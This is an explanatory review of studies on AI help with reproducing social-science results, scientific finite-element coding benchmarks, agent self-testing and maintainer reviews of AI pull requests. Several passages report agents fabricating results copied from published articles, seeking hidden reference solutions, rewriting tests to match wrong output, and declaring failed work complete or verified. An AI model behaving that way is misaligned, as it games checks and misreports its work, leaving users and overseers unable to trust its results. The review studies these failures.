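In most benchmarks the model works alone and a grader judges the result. A researcher can also use a model as a helper, or give it the whole task and check on it occasionally. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches with human-only work in a randomised experiment, reported in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. They revised the paper for PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026).

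At seven events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 small teams. Each team received a published social-science study and had seven hours for three tasks. The first was to reproduce a few of its results, which here means running the study's original code on the original data and getting the published numbers. The second was to find errors in the code. The third was to propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding depends on a questionable choice of method.

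Teams were randomly assigned to one of three levels of AI help. The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to pass the article, data and code to ChatGPT without reading them. They could run only code that ChatGPT supplied, though they could adjust file paths and software settings. Nobody checked that they followed this rule, so the experiment relied on their honesty.

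ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the first events and on GPT-4 or GPT-4o later. Teams at the last few events could also choose o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, but it could not open files and was of little use to the AI-led teams.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about Python. The original code was in one of two statistical languages, Stata (45 teams) or R (58 teams). ChatGPT's built-in tool for running code used Python, so AI-led teams first asked ChatGPT to do the analysis in Python. If that failed, they ran its Stata or R code on their own computers.

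### Correct numbers from faulty code

The two versions of the paper agree on how many teams reproduced the results and on the robustness checks, but they count coding errors differently. A major error is one that could, in theory, affect the study's claims.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
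| Proposed two good robustness checks | 29 of 33 (88%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |
| Major errors found per team, 2025 version | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Major errors found per team, PNAS version | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team, 2025 version | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Minor errors found per team, PNAS version | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The reproduction rate of AI-led teams was 57 percentage points lower than that of human-only teams. Adjusting for team size, academic rank, event and software widened the gap to 59 points (95% confidence interval 41 to 77). AI-led teams that succeeded took about three hours on average, twice as long as teams in the other two groups. There was no clear difference between AI-assisted and human-only teams. The adjusted rate was 2 points higher for human-only teams, with a confidence interval from 14 points higher to 11 points lower.

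In focus groups held the next year, members of AI-led teams described lines of reasoning that ChatGPT had made up, conversations too long for it to keep track of, and endless rounds of debugging. They already knew the main results, which may have affected how they remembered the work. Brodeur and colleagues consider the 37% a lower bound on what AI could do in 2024, since a purpose-built system could have used better prompts and tried several approaches at once.

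Reproducing a result was a weak check on the research. The organisers had deliberately picked studies with coding errors that were not publicly known, and had reproduced the chosen results themselves with minimal changes. A team could therefore match the published number exactly and show only that faulty code had produced it.

One of the studies was about terrorism in Europe. According to the article, its outcome was the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of attacks per person, ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which researchers use to shrink very large values. The formula gives ln 1, or 0, for a country with no attacks, but the data contained positive values for such countries. The data also contained zeros for some countries whose figures were missing because the source covered only members of the European Union.

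In a study of housing discrimination, the code gave people recorded as "other" the same value as white people in a variable for people of colour. It also used city names with spelling mistakes, so it could treat one city as several. These errors don't make a program crash, and somebody has to know what the variables are supposed to mean to notice them.

With or without AI, most teams missed most of the known errors in their study, and on average they missed 85%. AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams. The difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams was small and could be due to chance.

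### What changed between the two versions

Multiplying the average number of errors found per team by the number of teams gives a total of 173 in the 2025 version and 196 in the PNAS version. Major errors rose from 75 to 90 and minor ones from 98 to 106, so the researchers must have recounted the errors and probably reclassified some.

The recount changed some of the conclusions. Human-only teams found the most minor errors in the 2025 version, but assisted teams found the most in the PNAS version, where none of the differences in minor errors is statistically significant. The 2025 version also reported that assisted teams found significantly more major errors than AI-led teams. In the PNAS version, that difference is still significant in the unadjusted averages (p = 0.017) but not after adjustment (p = 0.251).

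Human-only teams still found more major errors than assisted teams, and the adjusted difference grew from 0.65 errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.15) to 1.02 (0.30 to 1.74). The unadjusted difference is less convincing, with a p-value of 0.049 in the PNAS version. The number of major errors also varied widely among human-only teams, with an average of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so a few very productive teams account for much of the advantage.

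### Why ChatGPT might have made teams worse at finding errors

The obvious explanation is that people with an assistant read the code less carefully, but the data on how much the assisted teams used ChatGPT are too weak to test this. In 2025, Brodeur and colleagues saw some support for it. Teams that sent more than the median of 19 prompts found 0.53 major errors on average, and the others found 0.72. In the PNAS version, however, lighter users found fewer errors. The groups had 17 and 18 teams, the differences are not significant, and a team might send many prompts because it was already struggling.

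In the 2025 analysis, assisted teams working with Stata found about one fewer major error than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 1.71 fewer). Among teams working with R, there was almost no difference (0.60 fewer to 0.70 more). If having an assistant simply made people careless, the gap should have appeared with both languages. ChatGPT may have been less helpful with Stata, or the Stata studies may have had errors that were easier to find without help. The data cannot separate these explanations because the Stata and R teams worked on different studies.

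Assisted teams also had less programming experience, averaging 8.0 years compared with 9.4 for human-only teams. Random assignment can produce such a gap by chance, but the main analysis does not adjust for it, so it could explain part of the result. Differences in effort, which the experiment did not measure, could also have contributed. All participants became co-authors regardless of how well they did. Human-only teams may have tried harder because they had to rely on themselves, while assisted teams may have felt that ChatGPT was partly responsible for the errors.

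False alarms were probably not a major cause. If ChatGPT's output had led people to look for errors that did not exist, assisted teams should have reported more such errors, but they did not.

AI has since found errors that people overlooked. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of statistical analyses and found little overlap between them. The AI reviewers caught bugs that silently corrupted the calculations, and noticed when results typed into a report did not match the output of its code. GPT-4's poor performance in 2024 is therefore a poor predictor of how well a newer model would do this task.

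### Agents that rerun or rewrite published analyses

Rerunning old code has become much easier to automate. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the original code and data from 54 papers and asked for 221 results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right and reproduced every requested result for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex agent (not the 2021 model of the same name) got 62.1% of the results right and reproduced every requested result for 36% of the papers. On the 49 tasks with Python code, Claude Code made no mistakes and Codex got 40% right.

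These figures can't be compared directly with the 37% from 2024. The agents could install missing software and repair the code as they went, while the AI-led teams had to copy everything into and out of a chat window. Alizadeh and colleagues had also run the code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, so a person had already shown that the answer could be obtained.

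Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report this. Claude Code and Codex both reported it every time when they had only the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published article, Claude Code was right in 63% of these cases and Codex in 90%. When the agents were wrong, they tended to copy the expected numbers from the article.

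A third version of the request came with the article and encouraged the agents to look for defensible methods whose results matched it. Claude Code was then right on 70% of the impossible tasks and Codex on 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the fabricated results to this wording, but Claude Code did slightly worse with the article alone, so access to the answers seems to have been enough to make it fabricate results. Ten tasks are too few for precise estimates, but a researcher who wants an independent check should probably avoid giving the agent the published results.

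In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a task closer to the ones Poldrack gave GPT-4. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, with the results removed, and had to write new Python programs. The 48 studies came from economics and political science, and other researchers had already confirmed that their original code worked. None of that code was mainly in Python, so the agents could not simply recall it.

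The agents' coefficients, which describe how strongly one thing is related to another, had the same sign as the published ones in 75% to 91% of cases. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right in 68%. Over 80% of the coefficients produced by the best agent, GPT-5.4 in a framework called OpenCode, fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These percentages leave out coefficients for which an agent gave no usable answer, which was 14% for the best agent.

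The largest share of the mismatches came from articles that did not fully describe their methods. In one study, the data recorded political parties as numbers that the article did not explain. Claude Code guessed that 100 meant the Democrats, while GPT-5.4 correctly guessed 200. Both programs ran, but only GPT-5.4's was valid. A person could have settled the question by asking the authors or reading their code, but a better programmer with the same information as the models would also have had to guess.

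Asking an agent to repeat the work can reveal such guesses. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 of the papers. In 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs, the results differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, the same margin as before. The overall grades for each table were fairly stable, so a user who looked only at them would have missed much of this variation.

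A language model had traced the mismatches to their causes, and people checked a sample of its work. They agreed that 49 of 53 mismatches were meaningful but confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of the 49. The finding about incomplete articles is therefore plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Six days on an unpublished question

In all of these studies, somebody else had already chosen the question and the method. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left the method to the agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that a table of new data differs from the data a model normally receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000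 to spend on the model, and additional computing credits. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote, as reviewers for a leading conference would.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix one fault in the agent software but wrote none of the research code. Nearly all the collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

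The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the ideas reasonable and some minor results interesting, but they did not find the evidence convincing. One agent tried a few signals for detecting changed data, found that they did not work and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The code may well have computed each signal accurately, but the experiments could not support the conclusion. The hurdle model that fitted well in 2023 showed the same gap between accuracy and validity on a much smaller scale.

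More time would probably not have helped much. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed their work. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to design better experiments.

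Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them, and one caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to overturn its main finding. However, the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes 849 failed runs by ten models in Claude Code, of which 641 (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete.

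Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some graders had also helped write the evaluation. The graders had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all of the same failures recurred. They plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

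## Finite-element programs written and tested by the models of 2026

The agents with six days and an open question did all the engineering and failed mainly on method. Engineers often already have the method, in the form of textbook equations, and want a program that carries it out correctly. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 tasks of this kind in Python, with five attempts at each. The researchers specified the equations, inputs and outputs of every task in detail, which settled most questions of validity in advance, so the scores measure accuracy.

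### What a finite-element program computes

Finite-element analysis predicts how an object responds to forces, heat or other influences, for example how far a bridge sags under traffic. The equations for the whole object are usually too hard to solve exactly, so the program divides the object into small, simple pieces called elements, which meet at points called nodes. It then solves for the node positions at which all the forces balance.

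Take a steel bar with its left end fixed to a wall and a force F pulling on its right end. If the program divides the bar into two equal elements, each acts like a spring of stiffness k = E·A/L, where E describes the steel, A is the area of the bar's cross-section and L is the element's length. Call the movement of the middle node u₁ and that of the right end u₂. The forces balance when

k·u₁ = k·(u₂ − u₁) at the middle node

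k·(u₂ − u₁) = F at the right end

The solution is u₁ = F/k and u₂ = 2F/k. If the force stretches each element by 1 mm, the middle of the bar moves 1 mm and the end moves 2 mm. A realistic program does the same for thousands of nodes in two or three dimensions and collects the equations in a table of numbers called the stiffness matrix.

The tasks in the study are harder than this. Some involve metal that stays bent after the load is removed, so the program has to keep track of what has happened to the metal. Others involve rubber-like materials, thin plates, surfaces that come apart, or solid blocks that vibrate. The 17 tasks cover only 11 different problems, because four of the problems appear in two or three versions that differ in how much ready-made code they supply.

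A program with a mistake can run normally and return a plausible picture of a bending plate. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and easier version of the benchmark, describes how engineers guard against this. They compare the program's results with exact formulas for simple cases, check that the answer settles as the elements get smaller, and check that the results obey physical facts, such as that moving a whole object sideways causes no stress in it.

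### Good programs, weaker tests

In the first part of the experiment, each model wrote its program in a single reply and could not run it. Hamdi and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it agreed with a reference implementation on every prepared input. They also asked the models to write tests for the same tasks. A test counted only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected every faulty version they had assigned to it.

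| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs of the 15 models, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the fewest. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Fourteen of the 15 models divided a circle into triangles correctly every time, but the models succeeded in 4 of 75 attempts at writing the formulas for how a certain triangular plate element bends.

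The ranking for tests is quite different from the ranking for programs. Fable's tests failed about half the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which got barely half of its programs right, came third for tests.

One faulty program in the earlier benchmark swaps a beam's stiffnesses in its two bending directions. These can differ, as in a plank, which bends more easily when it lies flat than when it stands on edge. A test on a beam with a square cross-section can't reveal the swap, because the two stiffnesses are equal. The test that Mohammadzadeh and colleagues wrote uses stiffnesses of 0.04 and 0.06. Under the same load, the faulty program calculates a third too little bending in one direction and half too much in the other, so its results don't match the textbook formula and the test fails.

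Fable's scores were close to all or nothing, so its 49.9% does not mean that its tests would miss half of all errors. It got 100% on both versions of the rubber-like material task and 0% on all three versions of the main plate task, where GPT-6 Astra got 65% to 75%. Because a test has to reject every assigned fault, missing the same one each time is enough for a zero. The models wrote these tests for somebody else's programs, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well the models would check their own.

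### At least one success, or all of them

A model with a 60% success rate might always solve six tasks out of ten and never solve the other four, or it might solve every task but only on three attempts out of five. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, partly distinguish these cases. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced Pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where a system has to handle the same request properly every time.

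If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only successes. Hamdi and colleagues give the example of three successes in five attempts. The plain success rate is 60%. There are ten ways to choose three attempts out of five, and every one of them includes a success, because only two attempts failed. Pass@3 is therefore 100%. Only one of the ten selections consists of the three successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

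For the model that always solves the same six tasks out of ten, both measures would be 60%.

Pass@3 suits a user who can tell which of three programs is right. Pass^3 better fits someone who uses the model repeatedly without a reliable check, although the plain success rate is still what matters for a single program.

Models have become much more consistent. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 22.2% of single attempts at the hardest level, and its Pass^3 was 8.9%. On the finite-element tasks, Fable 5.1 reached a Pass^3 of 79.4% without running any code. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but requiring all three attempts to succeed lowered GPT-4o's score by more than half and Fable's by less than a tenth.

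### What running the code added

Six of the models then worked as agents in two set-ups. In the simpler one, SimpleAgent, the model could only run Python code and submit its program. In the other, OpenHands, it could also edit files, use the command line and browse the web. In preliminary runs, some OpenHands agents had tried to find the reference solutions on the computer, so the researchers blocked access to them. They did not block the internet, and some agents downloaded the public tasks of the earlier benchmark.

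| Model | Pass^3, single reply | Pass^3, SimpleAgent | Pass^3, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the six, gained most from running and revising its code with SimpleAgent, which raised its success rate from 32.9% to 65.9%. On a task about a vibrating bar, its successes in five attempts rose from zero to five. Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent had the highest Pass@3 of the six, 96.5%, up from 90.6%. Its Pass^3 was 77.1%, so it still failed some attempts at tasks it could solve.

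SimpleAgent raised the share of tasks that Luna solved at least once in three attempts (Pass@3) by ten percentage points, to 80.6%, but did not change the share it solved in all three (Pass^3).

Tools also made some results worse. Across the 102 combinations of model and task tested with each set-up, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41 and lowered it in 12, while OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. Kimi K3 had solved one of the tasks about separating surfaces five times out of five in a single reply, but with OpenHands it used up its allowance of two million tokens every time and submitted nothing. Exhausted budgets explain only some of the declines. With OpenHands, Luna fell from five successes to none on a task about a vibrating block, although it submitted a program each time.

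### How 249 wrong programs got past the agents' own tests

The agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. The agents had checked all 249 in some way. To find out why the checks failed, Hamdi and colleagues gave the full record of each case to three AI judges, which sorted the weaknesses into six kinds. A submission could show several kinds.

| Weakness | Wrong submissions | Example |
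|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks covered only general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 accepted a program partly because its stiffness matrix was symmetric |
| Expected values shared the program's error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the program and the tests |
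| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the program after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna's late change made the accumulated permanent strain negative |
| Tests were too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed |

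Testing on a cube can hide a mistake, just as the three readings of 5 hid the wrong divisor in the uncertainty function. A finite-element program calculates on a standard cube and uses a small matrix, the Jacobian, to convert the results to each element's real shape. For a cube that lines up with the axes, this matrix has one number repeated along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns by mistake therefore changes nothing for such a cube, but gives wrong answers on a distorted element.

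A correct program must have certain general properties, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix, but having them does little to show that the program is correct. If a program makes every entry of the matrix twice as large as it should be, the matrix is still symmetric and moving the whole object still causes no stress, but the simulated object is twice as stiff as the real one.

A program that simulates metal can easily share an error with its tests. Metal stretched beyond its elastic limit deforms permanently and then resists further stretching. Engineers can measure this hardening against the total stretch or against the permanent part alone. For a metal with an ordinary stiffness of 200 gigapascals, a hardening of 10 gigapascals by the second measure is 200 × 10 / 210, or about 9.5, by the first. A program that confuses the two measures returns stresses that look reasonable, and a test with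 the same confusion passes. Kimi K3 misread which measure was meant, and its program failed four of the benchmark's five checks as a result.

SimpleAgent accounts for 14 of the 15 cases of untested late changes. It accepts a program if the most recent run ended without an error, but it does not check that the submitted program is the one that ran. A few lines of ordinary software could add this check.

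The percentages in the table are approximate. All three judges agreed on 104 of the cases, and GPT-6 Astra assigned the label for the other 145. People read more than 20 of the records to work out the categories, but models assigned the final labels. Nobody sorted the 677 correct submissions this way, so their tests may have been just as narrow. If they were, narrow tests help explain why the errors were not caught, but they don't indicate that a particular program is wrong.

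### Passing self-tests in ordinary software

The same problem occurs outside engineering. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend real projects in Python and three other languages, one stage after another, and checked the new behaviour with hidden tests. A user could have learned almost nothing about whether the code would pass the hidden tests from the result of the agent's own last test. Of the stages in which that test passed, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. For the most successful agent, which ran Claude Opus 5.5, the rate was 68.6% when its own last test passed and 68.1% when it failed.

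In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to an older or unrelated problem. It had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that in at least 43 of 300 cases where an agent's work fell short, a test that counted against it in the grading had already appeared by name in the agent's own output and was still failing when it last appeared there. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents changed the code of video games that they could not run, and at least 191 of 617 unsuccessful attempts ended with a message that the agent's checks had passed or that it had verified the work.

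*VerifierBench* (2026) calls one cause "confirmatory self-testing". Agents had to write programs that grade other agents' solutions, and 16 of these graders imposed conditions that the task did not justify. The agents had tested eight of the 16 only on solutions that already met those conditions, so any further tests of that kind would also have passed.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared agents told to write new test files with agents told not to. None of the four models solved significantly more tasks either way, although the agents changed their habits as instructed on only 37% to 93% of the tasks. This result is consistent with SimpleAgent's gains if those gains come mostly from running the program and seeing it crash or return nonsense, rather than from the expected values that the model makes up.

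### A coder and a separate tester

Because so many wrong programs had passed tests written by the same agent that wrote the programs, Hamdi and colleagues tried splitting the work between two models. One model, the coder, writes the program and may run its code up to three times before it must hand a version to the other model, the tester. The tester works from the same specification but does not see the coder's conversation or, unlike an AI code reviewer, the source code. It receives a compiled version to run and writes tests for it. It then sends the coder written comments and the names of the failing tests. The tests stay in place for the next version, and only the tester can approve the final submission.

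With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 programs were correct. Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest of any configuration in the study. All six failures were on two of the 17 tasks. With the roles reversed, ten programs failed and Pass^3 was 84.7%. The difference between six and ten failures could easily be due to chance. The 85 runs with Astra as coder cost $65.72, or about 77 cents per program.

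In one run with Fable as coder, the task was to calculate how a sheet of rubber-like material deforms, with no ready-made code supplied. Fable tested its first version on a uniform deformation, for which an exact formula exists, and the result matched the formula to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tried other loads and other ways of dividing the sheet, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable used Astra's comments to correct one of the calculations that guide the search for a balance of forces, which reduced the failures to 4.

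Astra then shifted the whole edge of the sheet by the same distance in the same direction. A node in the middle should have shifted by that distance too, but in Fable's program it ended up in the wrong place. The program calculates stretching from the slopes of a set of functions, one for each node of an element. These functions always add up to 1, so their slopes must add up to 0, and a uniform shift then causes no stretching. One slope was wrong, so the sum was not 0 and the program calculated stretching where there was none. Fable found the error and corrected it. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark.

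It is unclear how much the second agent contributed to the pair's high scores, because Hamdi and colleagues never ran Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra as single agents. They could compare the pair only with programs that each model had written in a single reply, without running any code. Compared with those programs, the pair's Pass^3 was 20 points higher with Astra as coder and about 5 points higher with Fable as coder. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 20 points from OpenHands alone, and Opus 5 gained 11 from SimpleAgent, so some of the pair's improvement, perhaps most of it, may have come from being able to run code. The researchers call the two-agent configuration exploratory and say that a fair test would give one agent and two agents the same computing budget.

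*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) provides better evidence for using a separate tester, and compares the two arrangements directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small Python services, such as a room-booking system, and tests for them. A fresh copy of the same model, which had not seen the first one's conversation, then wrote its own tests, first from the specification and later with access to the code. The researchers measured how often each set of tests detected 46 errors that they or other models had planted in correct versions of the services. The original tests caught 85.1% and the fresh copy's tests caught 95.4%.

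Using another company's model brought no improvement, as GPT-5.5 also caught 85.1% in the same role, though it may have been the weaker tester. Starting fresh seems to have mattered more than switching to another company's model. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports, as Zhao and colleagues did, that models write weaker tests after seeing faulty code. *ExecCritic* (2026) goes further by keeping the tester's test fixed while another agent repairs the program, so the test can't be changed to fit the program.

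Independent tests can raise false alarms. All 15 programs that Sonnet 5.5 wrote for Sion and April were correct, but the fresh copy's tests would have blocked 14 of them from release. The main cause was a fault in the researchers' own software, which ran some of the tests incorrectly. The coding agent pointed this out when it refused to change its program. With that fault corrected, the tests would still have blocked 8 programs, mostly over behaviour that the specification had left open.

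### What the tester replaces

A separate tester does the job of a colleague who reads the specification and tries to break the program. Many researchers who write their own analysis code have never had such a colleague, so for them the tester adds a check for 77 cents without replacing anyone.

The tester's check is still a second reading of the same text by a similar kind of system. In the two versions of the experiment, coder and tester together approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. Only the reference implementations exposed them, so a user with a new problem, for which no reference exists, would have received all 16 with the tester's approval. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, distinguishes a checker with access to an independent source, which adds new evidence even if it is the same model, from agents that share a model and a context, which can share errors. A person can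 supply such a source, for instance a laboratory measurement, but an agent may be able to find one too.

The specification is harder to hand over to a model. People chose the law of elasticity for the rubber-like sheet and wrote down its equations. Nothing prompted either agent to check whether that law suits a given piece of rubber, and the code would have passed every test even if the law were wrong. The tester can at least flag open questions. In Sion and April's experiment, the fresh copy of the model often flagged points deliberately left undecided in the specification, such as whether the system should accept an empty identifier for a payment, while the original coding agent never did. Someone who knows what the service is for then has to settle those points.

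## Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed the tests

In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code, called a pull request. A maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or sends it back with comments. In March 2026, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents. Nearly all the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have sent many of them back.

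The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which scores a solution with the tests the developers wrote for their own fix. Its 500 tasks come from twelve Python projects, and people screened them to remove tests that would reject valid solutions.

### How the reviews worked

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One works on Sphinx, which turns text files into documentation, and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly.

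Five models wrote the AI changes, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second half of 2025. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, on private copies of the old code. They knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones. METR admits that they may have guessed which, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer could remember how the project had fixed a problem.

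METR made two allowances for the models. It deleted debugging files the agents had left behind, and it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though projects normally expect contributors to supply tests.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the benchmark's tests, which worked against the models. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because it found that about a sixth of the benchmark's tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected solution in only one task. It did not choose those changes at random, but correcting for the error rate they suggested made little difference to the results.

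The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Comparing the two times would show whether checking an agent's work is quicker than doing it, but METR doesn't report either.

### Why a raw 34% counts as 50%

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR measured how often they rejected good work by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only about 32 of them (68%).

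METR divides each model's maintainer acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human changes. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated tests accept all of the human changes, so METR doesn't adjust the test scores.

On average, the adjusted score was 24 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted score was 35 points below it. These gaps imply that, on average across the five models, about 58% of the changes passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about a third.

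According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment. The averages suggest a figure closer to four in ten. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing AI changes and 68% of the human ones, and dividing the AI rate by the human rate gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 59%.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. If they recognised some of the old fixes and accepted them for that reason, 68% is too high and the adjustment underrates the models. The 68% also comes from a small sample, about 32 acceptances out of 47 human changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The reported gap of 24 points would shrink to about 15 with a baseline of 54% and widen to about 29 with one of 80%, so the gap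 is real but its size is uncertain.

When experienced maintainers reviewed fixes that their own projects had already accepted, they approved 68% of them. Expert reviewers can therefore be expected to disagree a good deal, even when their review is the most authoritative check.

Most of that disagreement was about finishing touches. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to being fit to merge. The human changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them reached at least 80%. METR therefore repeated its analysis, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it above 80%. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about details can't explain the whole gap.

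The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The differences may come from the projects, the kinds of problem they supplied, or one strict maintainer, since Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but less sure of the exact numbers, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and the estimates rely on extrapolation.

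### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change did not properly solve the reported problem, it broke something else in the project, or the code was of poor quality.

An invented example shows how a change can pass its tests and still fail in each of these ways. Suppose a documentation tool produces a broken link when a page title starts or ends with a space. The developers' fix removes spaces at both ends, but they only test a title that ends with a space.

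A change can pass the tests and still be incomplete, break another feature or make the code harder to maintain. Suppose an agent is asked to make a documentation tool remove spaces from the start and end of lines. It might remove only the spaces at the end, which fixes half the problem. It might put the fix in a shared function that the tool also uses for code samples, so that every Python example in the manual loses its indentation. The tests would catch this only if one of them covered code samples. Or it might get the behaviour right but copy twenty lines from an existing function instead of calling it. Users wouldn't notice, but a programmer who later fixed a bug in those lines would have to know that there was a second copy.

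Better tests would catch the faults in the first two agents' changes. The stricter tests that Yu and colleagues wrote for the same benchmark rejected about one in five passing solutions, probably for similar faults. The third agent's change would pass any test of behaviour, and it would also pass a style check for long lines. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists duplicated logic among the faults that a passing change can contain, along with unnecessary complexity, fragile assumptions and poor error handling.

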